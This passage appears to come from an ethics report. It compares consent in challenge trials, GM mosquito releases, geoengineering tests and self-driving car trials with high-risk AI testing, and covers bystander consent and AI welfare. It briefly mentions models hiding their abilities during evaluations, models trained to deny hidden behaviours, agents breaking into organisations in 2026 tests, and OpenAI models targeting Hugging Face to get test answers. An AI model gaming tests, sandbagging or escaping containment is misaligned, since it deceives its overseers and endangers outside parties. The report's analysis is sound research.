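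The argument about reasonable risk is weaker than it looks, because a trial can be reasonably safe for healthy people and dangerous for someone with a heart condition, and a large fee gives that person a reason to hide the condition. An ethics board's approval does not solve this problem. Better medical screening might solve it more fairly than low pay would.

Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment*, point out that paying for risk would depart from most guidelines but might change payments only slightly in the kinds of study that ethics boards now accept. Grimwade and colleagues suggest that the price could be based on the amount society is willing to spend to prevent a death. If that amount were £2 million (an invented figure), a 1-in-a-million risk of death would add £2 to a volunteer's fee and a 1-in-10,000 risk would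 add £200. A 1-in-1,000 risk would add £2,000, which is more than the average total payment of about £1,300 in the 25 trials for which the experts supplied figures.

### Whether understanding raises support

Most people are unfamiliar with challenge trials. In the British survey, 78% had not heard of a COVID-19 challenge study, and some respondents wrongly believed that deliberate infection was a normal part of vaccine testing. Comprehension questions help surveys measure opinions about the actual proposal. But excluding everyone who fails them may raise measured support if people who misunderstand the proposal are more often opposed to it.

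The survey by Broockman and colleagues gives some idea of the size of this effect, because its main result includes people who failed the comprehension questions. About half of the respondents (1,529 of 2,988) answered all four correctly, and 86% of them preferred the challenge trial. Overall support was 75%, so support among everyone else must have been about 63%.

People who understood the challenge trial may have favoured it partly because they understood it. The question that people most often got wrong was which trial would lead to more deaths among its participants, and someone who wrongly thought it was the challenge trial would have had good reason to oppose it. But understanding was not randomly assigned. People with more scientific knowledge, for example, were more likely to answer correctly, and they may have favoured challenge trials for other reasons.

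Carelessness is another possible cause. A person who clicks at random between two trials will choose the challenge trial half the time, which pulls the result towards 50%. If five in eight of the people who failed the questions clicked at random and the rest supported the challenge trial at the same rate as those who passed, support in the group would be

(5/8 × 50%) + (3/8 × 86%) ≈ 63%,

which matches the actual figure without any effect of understanding. The share of random clickers here is only a guess, and a rather high one given that the researchers had already removed people who failed attention checks. But a few careless respondents did apparently remain. In Hong Kong, where under 1% of the population identifies as white, 26 of the 208 respondents in this part of the survey said they were white. They did little better than chance on the comprehension questions, and 42% of them chose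 the challenge trial.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on the American results, from which Elsey and colleagues excluded 474 people. If 63% of those people had supported vaccine trials, including them would have lowered support from 79% to about 75%. If all of them had been opposed, support would still have been 60%. These figures ignore the population weighting, but they show that the exclusions cannot have created the majority.

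None of these studies compares informed people with uninformed ones. Barker and colleagues asked twice whether the study should take place, but both times after everyone had seen the animation. The American respondents all read the explanation before giving an opinion. These surveys therefore cannot show whether explaining the risks and benefits changed how accepting people were. To find out, researchers would have to give the explanation to a random selection of respondents and withhold it from the rest.

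The surveys also measured opinion when there was no campaign against the trials and no recent accident. Elsey and colleagues expect that hostile publicity would turn some people against the trials. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how the public would react if a volunteer became seriously ill. A death in a challenge trial might change opinion a great deal, particularly among people who had accepted the trial because they trusted the scientists to keep it safe.

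## Public decisions on research that puts bystanders at risk

Unlike challenge trials, some research mainly endangers people who never volunteered, such as those who live near a test site or use the roads where testing takes place. Communities and governments have occasionally had to decide whether to allow such research. Their decisions are useful evidence because, unlike survey answers, they had consequences for the people making them.

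### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

After an outbreak of dengue fever in Key West in 2009, the local mosquito authority took an interest in Oxitec, a British biotechnology company. Oxitec breeds male *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito species that spreads dengue and Zika, with a genetic modification that kills most of their offspring. Males don't bite, and if enough of them mate with wild females, the population shrinks.

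By 2016 Oxitec planned to release three million genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 people near Key West. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial that August after finding no potential harm to health or the environment. KUNC's *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika* reports that the board of the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District held two non-binding votes in November in response to vocal opposition. Most of the board's members had to stand for election themselves. Roen's *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* gives the vote counts.

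| Who voted | For the trial | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County, which includes the Keys | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

The wording of the ballot question cannot explain why Key Haven voted no. The question, quoted in full in ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016), told voters that the trial would suppress "an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases" and mentioned no risk, so it probably favoured a yes. Turnout was also high, with 643 people voting in a place with about 1,000 inhabitants, including children, so the opponents were not just a vocal few.

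Opponents said they did not want to be guinea pigs. Mila de Mier, who led the protest, also objected that there was little long-term research, that some of the offspring survive, and that the insects might permanently change the local environment. Others saw no urgent need. WLRN's *Keys Voters Have Their Say On GMO Mosquitoes* (2016) reports that the county had recorded six cases of Zika, all in people infected elsewhere, while neighbouring Miami-Dade had more than 250. The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety.

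*Genetically Modified (GM) Mosquito Use to Reduce Mosquito-Transmitted Disease in the US* (Adalja, Sell and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of Key Haven taken a year earlier. The researchers posted a questionnaire to all 456 households and analysed 88 replies. Of the 86 people who answered the main question, 58% opposed using the mosquitoes there. Opponents most often ticked a general concern about safety as their reason. Most had read or heard at least something about the plan, but the survey didn't test whether what they had heard was true.

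In that survey, people who thought they or someone they knew might catch dengue or a similar disease were much less likely to be opposed. Each step up a five-point scale of likelihood multiplied the odds of opposition by 0.31, after allowing for gender and for whether the person saw a need to control mosquitoes. For someone with a 75% chance of being opposed, one step up the scale would mean a chance of about 48%. Only 15% thought catching such a disease was likely.

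People do not always reject a nearby hazard whose benefit seems remote. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes* (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier survey of 400 residents of Key West and neighbouring Stock Island, conducted in June 2012, when the release was due to take place in Key West itself. About half had heard of the plan. Of those, 57% supported it, 25% were neutral and 18% were opposed.

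The difference between the two surveys may come partly from their samples. Only 22% of the Key Haven households that received the questionnaire replied, and only 75 of the 400 people in the Key West survey lived in the homes that the researchers had first drawn at random. Key Haven residents had also heard three more years of argument, and they may have resented being the test site for everyone else. Fear of disease does not explain the difference, because only about 12% of the Key West respondents who knew of the plan thought their family was likely to catch dengue, and supporters were no more worried than opponents. The description of the insects does not explain it either, since both surveys called them genetically modified and sterile.

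After the 2016 votes, the board ruled out Key Haven and approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys, at a site it had yet to choose. Most of the 58% of county voters who supported a trial had no reason, when they voted, to expect it in their own neighborhood.

The trial did not begin for another four years, and by then the board was less willing to consult residents. Oxitec had developed a new version of the mosquito, whose female offspring die while the males survive. When the board met in August 2020 to consider it, residents asked for another referendum and many repeated the slogan "I do not consent", according to the local newspaper Keys Weekly. No board member spoke in favour of one. Goodman pointed out that 47 residents had caught dengue and called the decision "our job and our job alone". The board approved the trial by 4 votes to 1.

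Oxitec began releasing genetically modified mosquitoes in Florida in the spring of 2021 by placing boxes of eggs on the land of six volunteers. More people had offered to host a box than the company needed (Smithsonian magazine, *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes Take Flight to Fight Invasive Species in Florida*). The hosts had agreed to take part, but mosquitoes don't stay on one property. "There is no means for anyone to opt out," Barry Wray, a leading opponent, told The Washington Times (2021). Oxitec released nearly five million mosquitoes over seven months (Adalja, 2026, *The Mosquito Man Was Right*).

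### Geoengineering tests in Sweden and California

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, usually to counter global warming. SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering project, was meant to release a small quantity of particles high in the atmosphere and study how they behave, because a layer of such particles could reflect sunlight. The team planned a flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, that would have released no particles. According to the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, the flight was meant to test the balloon's steering, power and communications. The group says that more than 300 balloons flew at such heights in 2019, and that this one was expected to land in a very thinly populated area.

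The flight therefore posed about as much physical danger to people in Kiruna as an ordinary research balloon. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, still demanded that the flight be cancelled. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* argues that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and complains that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large.

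The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, had the final say. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), it promised to fly only if the test was legal and "ethically appropriate". It decided against the flight at the end of March 2021. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the company described scientists as divided over geoengineering, and that Harvard's advisory committee wanted public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there. The Harvard team accepted the committee's advice, and the project ended in March 2024.

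Earlier consultation might not have saved the solar geoengineering test flight. Oksanen (2023), in *Dimming the midnight sun?*, records that the Saami Council objected to the project's aims as well as to the lack of consultation. The campaigners in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* (2021) call solar geoengineering itself a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. People who hold that view would reject even a perfectly safe test because they object to its purpose.

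The second case did involve a release. In spring 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying tiny droplets of salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, an old aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were studying whether such a spray could brighten clouds over the sea so that they reflect more sunlight. Those exposed were mainly visitors to the ship and nearby residents.

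The city, the museum's landlord, stopped the spraying in early May, saying the spraying violated the lease. Consultants hired by the city then found little to no risk, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. The five-member council still voted unanimously on 5 June to end the experiment.

The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) gives the council's reasons. The researchers had not told the city or the public about the study before it began, and had not approached the regional regulators for air and water quality. Councillors also wanted more analysis of the health effects and were uneasy about spraying so close to the public, especially young people. The first two complaints were about the researchers' conduct, so no finding about the safety of salt water could have answered them.

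### Self-driving cars on public roads

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, without a vote by the people who would share the streets with the cars. Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), which campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, decided to survey those people early the next year. In its *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017), the group explains that people had nowhere to say how they felt about "being included in a potentially dangerous experiment".

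Respondents to a BikePGH survey minded self-driving car tests in Pittsburgh less than the group expected. They felt slightly more comfortable sharing the road with the test cars than with human drivers, although many described close calls (results reviewed in BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019*, 2019). StateScoop's *Pedestrian survey finds ‘surprising’ acceptance of self-driving vehicles* adds that they often accepted research on the city's public streets. In a national survey at about the same time, more than three quarters of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

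The two surveys may not conflict, because riding in a self-driving car is different from walking past one. After repeating its survey in 2019, Bike Pittsburgh told TribLive that familiarity explained the difference, since most Americans had never encountered a self-driving car, while 61% of the city's pedestrians had. The respondents were the group's donors and other residents who chose to answer, so they may not have been typical of Pittsburgh.

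In March 2018, between the two surveys, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing there, and Uber also stopped testing in Pittsburgh. When it announced plans to resume in Pittsburgh, the mayor could only request a speed limit of 25 miles per hour for cars in self-driving mode. BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicles* records that the cars came back that July with people driving them. The death doesn't seem to have turned opinion in Pittsburgh against the technology. CBS News' *Bike Pittsburgh Survey Looks At Sharing The Road With Autonomous Vehicles* reports that most respondents in 2019 felt safer around the self-driving cars, though they also wanted rules requiring companies to share safety information.

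California's regulators suspended the driverless permits of another company, Cruise, in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. They also accused Cruise of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. As in Arizona, officials made this decision after someone had been hurt, so it doesn't show whether residents would have accepted the risk beforehand.

Opinion across Pennsylvania was less favorable than in Pittsburgh. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports a poll in which over half of respondents were uncomfortable sharing the road with driverless vehicles, and 60% were more likely to support a politician who would require a human safety operator. The state's House of Representatives had just passed a bill to allow testing without anyone in the car to take over. But 64% of respondents did not know that the state was considering new rules, so most of the people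 the bill would expose to the tests had little chance to object to it.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

A virus made more dangerous by gain-of-function research could in principle reach anyone if it escaped from a laboratory, so consulting only the people who live nearby would leave out most of those at risk. In the United States, the federal government has made the main decisions about this research, largely by controlling its own research funding.

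President Trump signed an executive order on gain-of-function research in May 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, announced its first measures the same month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June it began terminating or suspending projects it considered dangerous. The full policy, which followed in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for certain high-risk studies and expands independent review of others, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

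Earlier rules on high-risk life science research applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on how serious the consequences of an experiment could be (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The new policy restricts two categories, dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern". The NIH director justifies the ban by citing the danger to American lives and presents it as fulfilling a pledge to the public (NIH, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

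The public probably had no settled view of gain-of-function research. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) found that 55% of 1,060 likely voters in May 2026 were not very or not at all familiar with it. Pollsters then gave a one-sentence definition and asked whether Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious-disease official, had told the truth about funding it; 43% said no and 36% said yes. This suggests distrust of the people who paid for the research, but someone could distrust Fauci and still want the experiments to continue under stricter control.

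### Where the cases disagree

| Case | Who was nearest | Asked beforehand? | Could the harm be undone? | Trust in the sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Haven, 2016 | Residents of the release site | Yes, by ballot | Probably, but opponents feared lasting effects | Few disliked the mosquito district; views of Oxitec not measured | Board moved the trial |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | People around Kiruna | No | Yes for the balloon; disputed for the technology | Not measured | Cancelled |
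| Alameda, 2024 | Ship's visitors and nearby residents | No | Probably | Not measured; council faulted the researchers' conduct | Ended |
| Pittsburgh, from 2016 | Other road users | No | Not a death or serious injury | Respondents wanted companies to disclose more | Continued, with a pause |
| Pathogen research | Potentially everyone | No | Not once an epidemic spreads | Many doubted officials' honesty | Federal funding restricted |

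Living near the hazard was associated with opposition in Key Haven and Alameda, but not in Key West or Pittsburgh. Familiarity may explain Pittsburgh, where people had already encountered self-driving cars, but it cannot explain Key West, where nobody had yet seen a genetically modified mosquito.

Asking people beforehand did not reliably produce acceptance either. Key Haven residents voted against the trial, which kept it out of their community, while Pittsburgh's cyclists had no vote and were mostly content. In Alameda, the failure to ask beforehand became one of the council's reasons for stopping an experiment that its consultants considered safe.

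A salt spray test and an empty balloon flight were stopped while cars that could kill somebody stayed on the road, although one might expect people to be most tolerant of tests whose effects fade. Part of the reason is that the two sides had different harms in mind. Oxitec says its modified genes do not persist in the environment, as Smithsonian magazine reported after the trial, but de Mier worried about permanent change. In Sweden, the Saami Council was concerned about what might follow if the research succeeded.

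Trust in the sponsor is the hardest feature to compare, because hardly anyone measured it. The Key Haven survey, an exception, found that only 11 respondents had an unfavourable opinion of the mosquito district and 3 gave no opinion. At least 36 of the 50 respondents who opposed the mosquitoes were therefore favourable or neutral towards the district that wanted to use them, so distrust of the district was not the main source of opposition. The survey did not ask about Oxitec, which opponents might have viewed differently.

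The outcomes seem to have depended at least as much on who could refuse. Alameda owned the pier, the Swedish Space Corporation ran the launch site, and the mosquito board controlled the trial. Pittsburgh's mayor could only make requests. The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had no say over the tests and did not know about them.

### Whom the objectors represent

These few cases are on record because people argued about them. The hundreds of balloon flights that nobody contested don't appear here. A list of controversies therefore overstates how often the public objects to research, and it can't be used to estimate what share of risky tests a community would refuse.

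Organised opponents can also be unlike the people at risk. De Mier's petition against the mosquitoes gathered more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys. Alameda's council heard from people across the world. At the mosquito board's meeting in 2020, only five of the more than 30 people who signed up to speak were in favour, although 58% of the county's voters had supported a trial four years earlier. The mosquito was a newer version by then and opinion may have shifted, but people who take the time to attend a meeting are rarely a representative sample.

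A representative sample may be the wrong way to measure acceptance when some people face more of the risk. Key Haven residents, who would live with the modified mosquitoes, had more at stake than people 50 miles away, and arguably a stronger claim to be heard. Key Haven cast 643 votes and the county about 40,000, so a random sample of 1,000 voters would have included roughly 16 people from Key Haven, and their answer would have been hidden in an overall result of 58% approval. National polls on AI have the same problem, because they give someone whose company's servers an agent might attack the same weight as anyone else.

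People with a stronger claim to be heard do not necessarily have a right of veto. When the board spared Key Haven, it moved the trial to other people, who never got to vote on holding it in their own neighbourhood. Those who might have caught dengue also had a stake in the trial, and people far from Alameda who might benefit from research on a warming climate had a stake in the council's decision there. Hiar (2024), in *Geoengineering faces a local vote with global consequences*, points out that a council elected by a community of 77,000 was deciding whether internationally significant research could go ahead.

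Asking the people most exposed also requires being able to identify them. Oxitec knew which streets its mosquitoes would reach, but a developer testing an AI agent with internet access doesn't know whose systems the agent might enter if containment fails. The developer could at least consult the operators of the most likely targets, such as large code-hosting sites.

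## Who consents: volunteers, AI systems and bystanders

Most people accept challenge trials, so someone defending high-risk AI tests might argue from them by analogy:

1. Deliberately creating a risk is acceptable if the risk is limited, the research is useful, and the people at risk have consented.
2. High-risk AI tests can be limited and useful.
3. Therefore, high-risk AI tests can be acceptable.

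The conclusion does not follow because step 2 leaves out consent. The defender would also have to show that the people at risk in an AI test have agreed to it, or that something else can replace their agreement.

### Where the analogy fails

The conditions about limits and usefulness carry over fairly well to AI testing. Doctors limit the risk of a challenge trial by screening volunteers, choosing the dose and watching for complications. AI testers can cut off the internet, shorten the test or monitor the model as it runs. But doctors usually know roughly how ill a given dose will make people, while testers run a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out how dangerous the model is. Testers can raise the danger in stages, much as doctors begin with a low dose, but this works less well if the model hides its abilities in the early stages.

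Consent does not work the same way in an AI test as in a challenge trial. A challenge trial volunteer is the research subject and also bears most of the risk, so one person's agreement covers both roles. In an AI test, the subject is a computer system, and the risk may fall on people who have nothing to do with the research.

| Party | Role | Can they understand the risk? | Can they refuse or withdraw? |
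|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in a challenge trial | Subject, and main bearer of the risk | Yes, if researchers explain it well | Yes, though leaving does not undo the infection |
| Participant in an uplift study | Subject, and bearer of some of the risk | Yes | Yes, though leaving does not undo what they learned |
| AI system under test | Subject | Disputed | Only as far as training and the testers allow |
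| Bystander | Bearer of the risk if containment fails | Usually never hears of it | No |

A challenge trial relies on consent to justify the risk to volunteers and on quarantine to protect everyone else, while a test of an AI agent usually relies on containment alone. The closest medical comparison to an agent escaping containment is a volunteer leaving quarantine while infectious.

### What volunteers can agree to

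Consent lets people apply their own values to a risk. Two healthy adults who face the same chance of serious illness may reasonably decide differently because only one of them has young children. A doctor or an ethics board can estimate that chance, but can't know how much it matters to each person.

People who attempt harmful tasks with an AI's help in an uplift study can consent to the risk of a laboratory accident or a distressing task, but they can't consent on behalf of anyone whom another participant might later harm using what the study taught. The right to withdraw doesn't protect outsiders either, because a participant who leaves early keeps the skills they have learned.

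Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. That usually means recruiting more people, and if the task is truly dangerous, more people then learn how to do it.

Vaccaro and colleagues would avoid most of this danger by using stand-in tasks, after checking that performance on them predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest, for example, requiring a stand-in to explain more than 25% of the variation in new data, though one that only just passed would leave almost three quarters unexplained.

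### AI systems as test subjects

Most high-risk tests have no human participants, only an AI system that the testers deceive, provoke or threaten. They can wrong the system only if it is a moral patient, meaning something that others can wrong or benefit for its own sake. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* distinguishes this status from sentience, the capacity for experiences that matter to the one having them, such as suffering or pleasure. Many people think sentience is what makes something a moral patient, but some think having its own goals or desires is enough.

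Some people think a language model cannot be wronged because it is just a program that produces text. On this view, a model that writes that it does not want to be shut down is reproducing a pattern in its training data, and lying to it is no worse than crashing a car to test the seat belts. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which quotes the remark, lists some of the harms of wrongly attributing experience to AI, including misplaced attachment and badly directed resources and safeguards. In high-risk tests, this mistake could make testers hesitate to deceive a model and miss an ability that later hurts people.

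Others would take precautions because they are unsure. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic or both, and that AI companies have a responsibility to act on that possibility. One way to state the reasoning is that a precaution is worthwhile if

c × h > k,

where c is the chance that the system is a moral patient, h is the harm that the precaution would prevent if it is, and k is the cost of the precaution.

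The formula shows why the two sides can disagree about some precautions and not others. Running a distressing scenario only as often as necessary has almost no downside, so it could be worthwhile even if c is very small. For a ban on deceiving the models being tested, k would be much larger, because it would include the harm to people from dangerous models that the tests then missed. Someone who thinks AI systems probably have interests could still oppose such a ban. Nobody knows how to measure c or h, so a person can get almost any answer from the formula by choosing the numbers.

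Some arguments for caution do not depend on consciousness. *AI Welfare Risks* (Moret, 2025) argues that near-future systems might have welfare under every major theory of well-being, including those that define it as the satisfaction of desires. On that view, training a system by reward and restricting its behaviour could both harm it. *Lions and tigers and AI, oh my*, which adapts animal-welfare principles to AI, suggests that any distress in a conscious AI would come from obstacles to its goals, such as conflicting instructions or hostile messages, rather than from hard work. If this speculative claim is right, red-teaming would be among the worst things to do to such a system, because testers create those obstacles on purpose.

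### What an AI's agreement would mean

If AI systems might have interests, testers could try asking them for permission. *Lions and tigers and AI, oh my* points out an advantage over animal research, since a conscious AI could report its internal states in words before it came to harm.

A language model's reports depend on its training, which the developer carries out. A developer could train a model to agree to every test, and its "yes" would then show only that the training had worked. Researchers have already trained models to deny having hidden behaviours. A "no" would also be hard to interpret, since a model trained on human writing might object to a dangerous experiment simply because people in that writing do.

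Informed consent would also spoil many tests, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Medical researchers partly solve a similar problem by asking participants in placebo-controlled trials to agree in advance not to know whether they are getting the real drug. A developer could similarly ask a model to agree in advance to some undisclosed tests. But a model normally starts each test run with no memory of earlier conversations, and a developer may carry out many thousands of runs, so it is unclear whether agreement in one run would count in the others.

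In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 48% of US adults thought an AI system's statements about its own experience would be very or extremely important in determining whether it has any. Among AI researchers, who know more about how training shapes such statements, the figure was 34%.

### Whether safety and welfare conflict

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that protecting people from AI may conflict with treating AI well. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument that the practices safety researchers recommend would often be ethically troubling if models had interests. Deception is the clearest example, because many standard safety evaluations mislead the model about its situation. Some safety researchers may conclude that they should leave welfare to ethicists so that it does not delay urgent work.

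In *Understand, align, cooperate*, Robert Long accepts that there are real tensions between AI safety and AI welfare but calls the choice between them a false one, because many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people. Long also worries that constant talk of trade-offs could become self-fulfilling if it leads people to overlook those measures.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that welfare-like states in language models matter for safety. Safety researchers would then have a reason to study these states without first settling whether a model feels anything. The argument is useful for people who doubt that AI is conscious, but it supports protecting the model only when that also serves human safety, so it would give no reason to avoid a distressing test that made people safer.

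Eleos AI, a research organisation where Long works, accepts in *Research priorities for AI welfare* that techniques for controlling AI may be justified or even necessary, because the systems may not be moral patients, the harm to them may be small, or the benefit may be worth it. But it thinks it would be unwise to treat powerful agents only as adversaries, and wants research on more cooperative methods. It also warns that naive attempts to cooperate with AI systems could be pointless or dangerous. For example, a developer that let models opt out of hacking tests might learn little about the models it most needed to test.

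Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) disagreed in much the same way. Some commented that safety and welfare are likely to conflict, while one argued that people should pursue AI welfare through safety, because humans have a poor record of protecting others when it requires sacrifice and will probably give AI systems rights only if humans benefit too. One suggestion was to give AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, on the theory that this could make them safer to live with as well as better off.

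Developers have taken some steps on model welfare, but few resemble asking for consent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* notes that at least one leading company, Anthropic, has begun to assess potential welfare concerns, and cites its 2025 report on two new Claude models. Such an assessment could lead a developer to change or drop a test, but the developer still makes the decision. Governments have done less. MINT Research's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, finds digital minds almost entirely absent from major governance frameworks and reports that some US states have banned legal personhood for AI. Such a ban does not settle whether an AI system can suffer. The law often protects animals from cruelty even though they are not legal persons either.

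### An experiment on protecting the AI

In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues ran a short experiment, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, to test whether people care how a company treats an AI system that might have experiences. They asked respondents to imagine that it was 2034 and that they worked at a technology company. In this scenario, respondents had come to believe that the company's largest AI model "may have subjective experience" after using it, talking to its engineers and doing their own research.

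The sample consisted of 768 members of the public and 525 AI researchers, each randomly assigned one of three versions of the project description. One gave only the basic description. Another added that the company had no safeguards or norms to reduce the likelihood of the AI having negative or painful experiences, and the third added that it did. Everyone then rated their support from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

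| What respondents read about safeguards | Public: mean | Public: support | Public: neither | Public: oppose | Public: don't know | AI researchers: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 41.6% | 14.4% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 0.52 |
| The company has none | −0.70 | 20.9% | 10.9% | 60.5% | 7.8% | −0.60 |
| The company has them | 0.25 | 48.5% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 7.7% | 0.54 |

These safeguards protected the AI, not the public, but learning that the company had none still cut public support in half. If everyone who chose "neither" would let the project go ahead, acceptance would be about 62% with safeguards and 32% without.

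Telling people about safeguards made much less difference than giving them bad news. Across both samples, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between mentioning safeguards and saying nothing about them. For the public alone, the difference was 0.21 points with a standard error of about 0.12, so it could be due to chance. People who read nothing about safeguards seem to have either assumed that the company had some or not thought about them. The same may be true of containment. If so, a survey that doesn't mention containment would make a high-risk test look more acceptable than a survey that describes the weaknesses of the containment.

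The mention of pain cannot explain the fall in support, because the version with safeguards mentioned it too. It is harder to tell whether respondents were worried about people or about the AI. A company that takes no precautions for its AI may seem careless in general, and 59% of the public in the same survey thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the wider support they found for regulation and safeguards reflects concern for people or for AI, and the experiment has the same limitation.

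Overall, the AI researchers were more favourable than the public by 0.29 points, but the two groups gave almost the same rating to the project without safeguards. Technical knowledge evidently did not make people indifferent to this kind of risk. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, so the researchers who replied were perhaps unusually interested, although the invitation revealed only that the survey was about AI.

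Nobody in the story set out to provoke the AI or asked for its agreement. Still, the result suggests that many people would object to a test on a possibly sentient system if the testers did nothing to limit its suffering. It does not show that limiting the suffering would make them accept a danger to bystanders.

### How many people think AI can have experiences

The experiment told people to suppose that the AI might have experiences. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public how likely this actually was, the median answer was 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. AI researchers gave medians of 1%, 25% and 70%. The median probability that it would never happen was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers.

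Answers depended on the kind of experience. Respondents gave the earliest year in which they thought an AI system would be more likely than not to have various capacities. For subjective experience in general, 18% of the public chose 2024 and 24% chose "never". For positive and negative states such as pleasure and pain, 6% chose 2024 and 47% chose "never". People are more reluctant to attribute pain to AI than subjective experience in general, and pain matters most for the ethics of testing.

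The median respondent wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, far above the realistic possibility that concerns Long, Sebo and colleagues. But in the experiment, six in ten opposed the project when it had no safeguards, even though its AI only "may" have had experiences. People may therefore need less confidence to object to a particular case than their stated threshold suggests.

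If they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, 48% of the public would agree that the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment, while 28% would disagree. Only 33% would give such an AI the autonomy to act freely and not be under the control of others, and 51% would oppose this. Many people take a similar view of animals in research, wanting to protect them from cruelty without giving them the power to refuse. However, only 43% were in favour of society protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake, compared with 91% for animals.

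The respondents came from Prolific. AI systems have improved a lot since May 2024, so opinion may have changed in either direction. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that few people had thought about the subject beforehand. The survey at least shows that not everyone sees AI systems as mere equipment. 41% agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Never building such AI would avoid the problem of an AI's consent, provided that developers could tell which systems would have subjective experience. It would not protect bystanders, because a model without subjective experience can still break into a computer.

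### Why bystanders are hard to ask

A developer cannot obtain individual consent from everyone with a computer connected to the internet. Even if it could contact them all, somebody would refuse, so no test with a live connection could take place.

A defender of AI testing can fairly object to requiring unanimous consent, since people impose small risks on strangers all the time. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and ordinary life would be impossible if they had to. But most people endangered by traffic also benefit from roads, as drivers, passengers or customers. Few of the people endangered by an AI test will ever run one, so the defender needs to show that they benefit in some other way.

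They might gain a safer product. Suppose, using the same invented figures as in the earlier example, that a test has a 1% chance of causing a break-in and reduces the chance of one after release from 4% to 1%. If every one of 100,000 organisations is equally likely to be the victim, then

risk to each organisation without the test = 4% ÷ 100,000 = 4 in 10 million

risk to each organisation with the test = (1% + 1%) ÷ 100,000 = 2 in 10 million.

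If the developer will release the product anyway, each organisation is safer with the test and so has a reason to agree to it. Making each organisation safer is a stronger condition than the earlier one, which required only that total harm fall. It means that nobody bears extra risk for somebody else's benefit.

The risk is probably not spread so evenly. OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of the answers to their test. If a fifth of the risk during the test falls on one hosting site, its chance of a break-in from the test alone is 1 in 500. Unless that site also faces an unusually large risk after release, it would be much safer without the test. Most bystanders would have reason to agree to the test, but the most likely targets, which are the ones a developer could consult, would not.

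The calculation shows only that people would have reason to agree, not that they have agreed. A surgeon still has to ask a patient who has every reason to accept an operation. Defenders of AI tests have to rely on substitutes for the consent of the many bystanders whom nobody can ask.

### Substitutes for individual consent

**Approval by an elected body.** A legislature could set the conditions for high-risk tests, or a minister answerable to it could license them. Bystanders would then have some say through elections, where they could vote out representatives who allowed too much risk. Legislators could not realistically debate every test, but they could decide which safeguards developers may remove and when tests may use a live internet connection.

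Official approval would probably reassure some people more than others, since someone who distrusts the government has little reason to feel safer because it has licensed a test. In a nationally representative US survey from 2023, people with more trust in government were more likely to favour regulating AI, and people with more trust in AI companies were less likely to (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). The study did not cover approval of tests.

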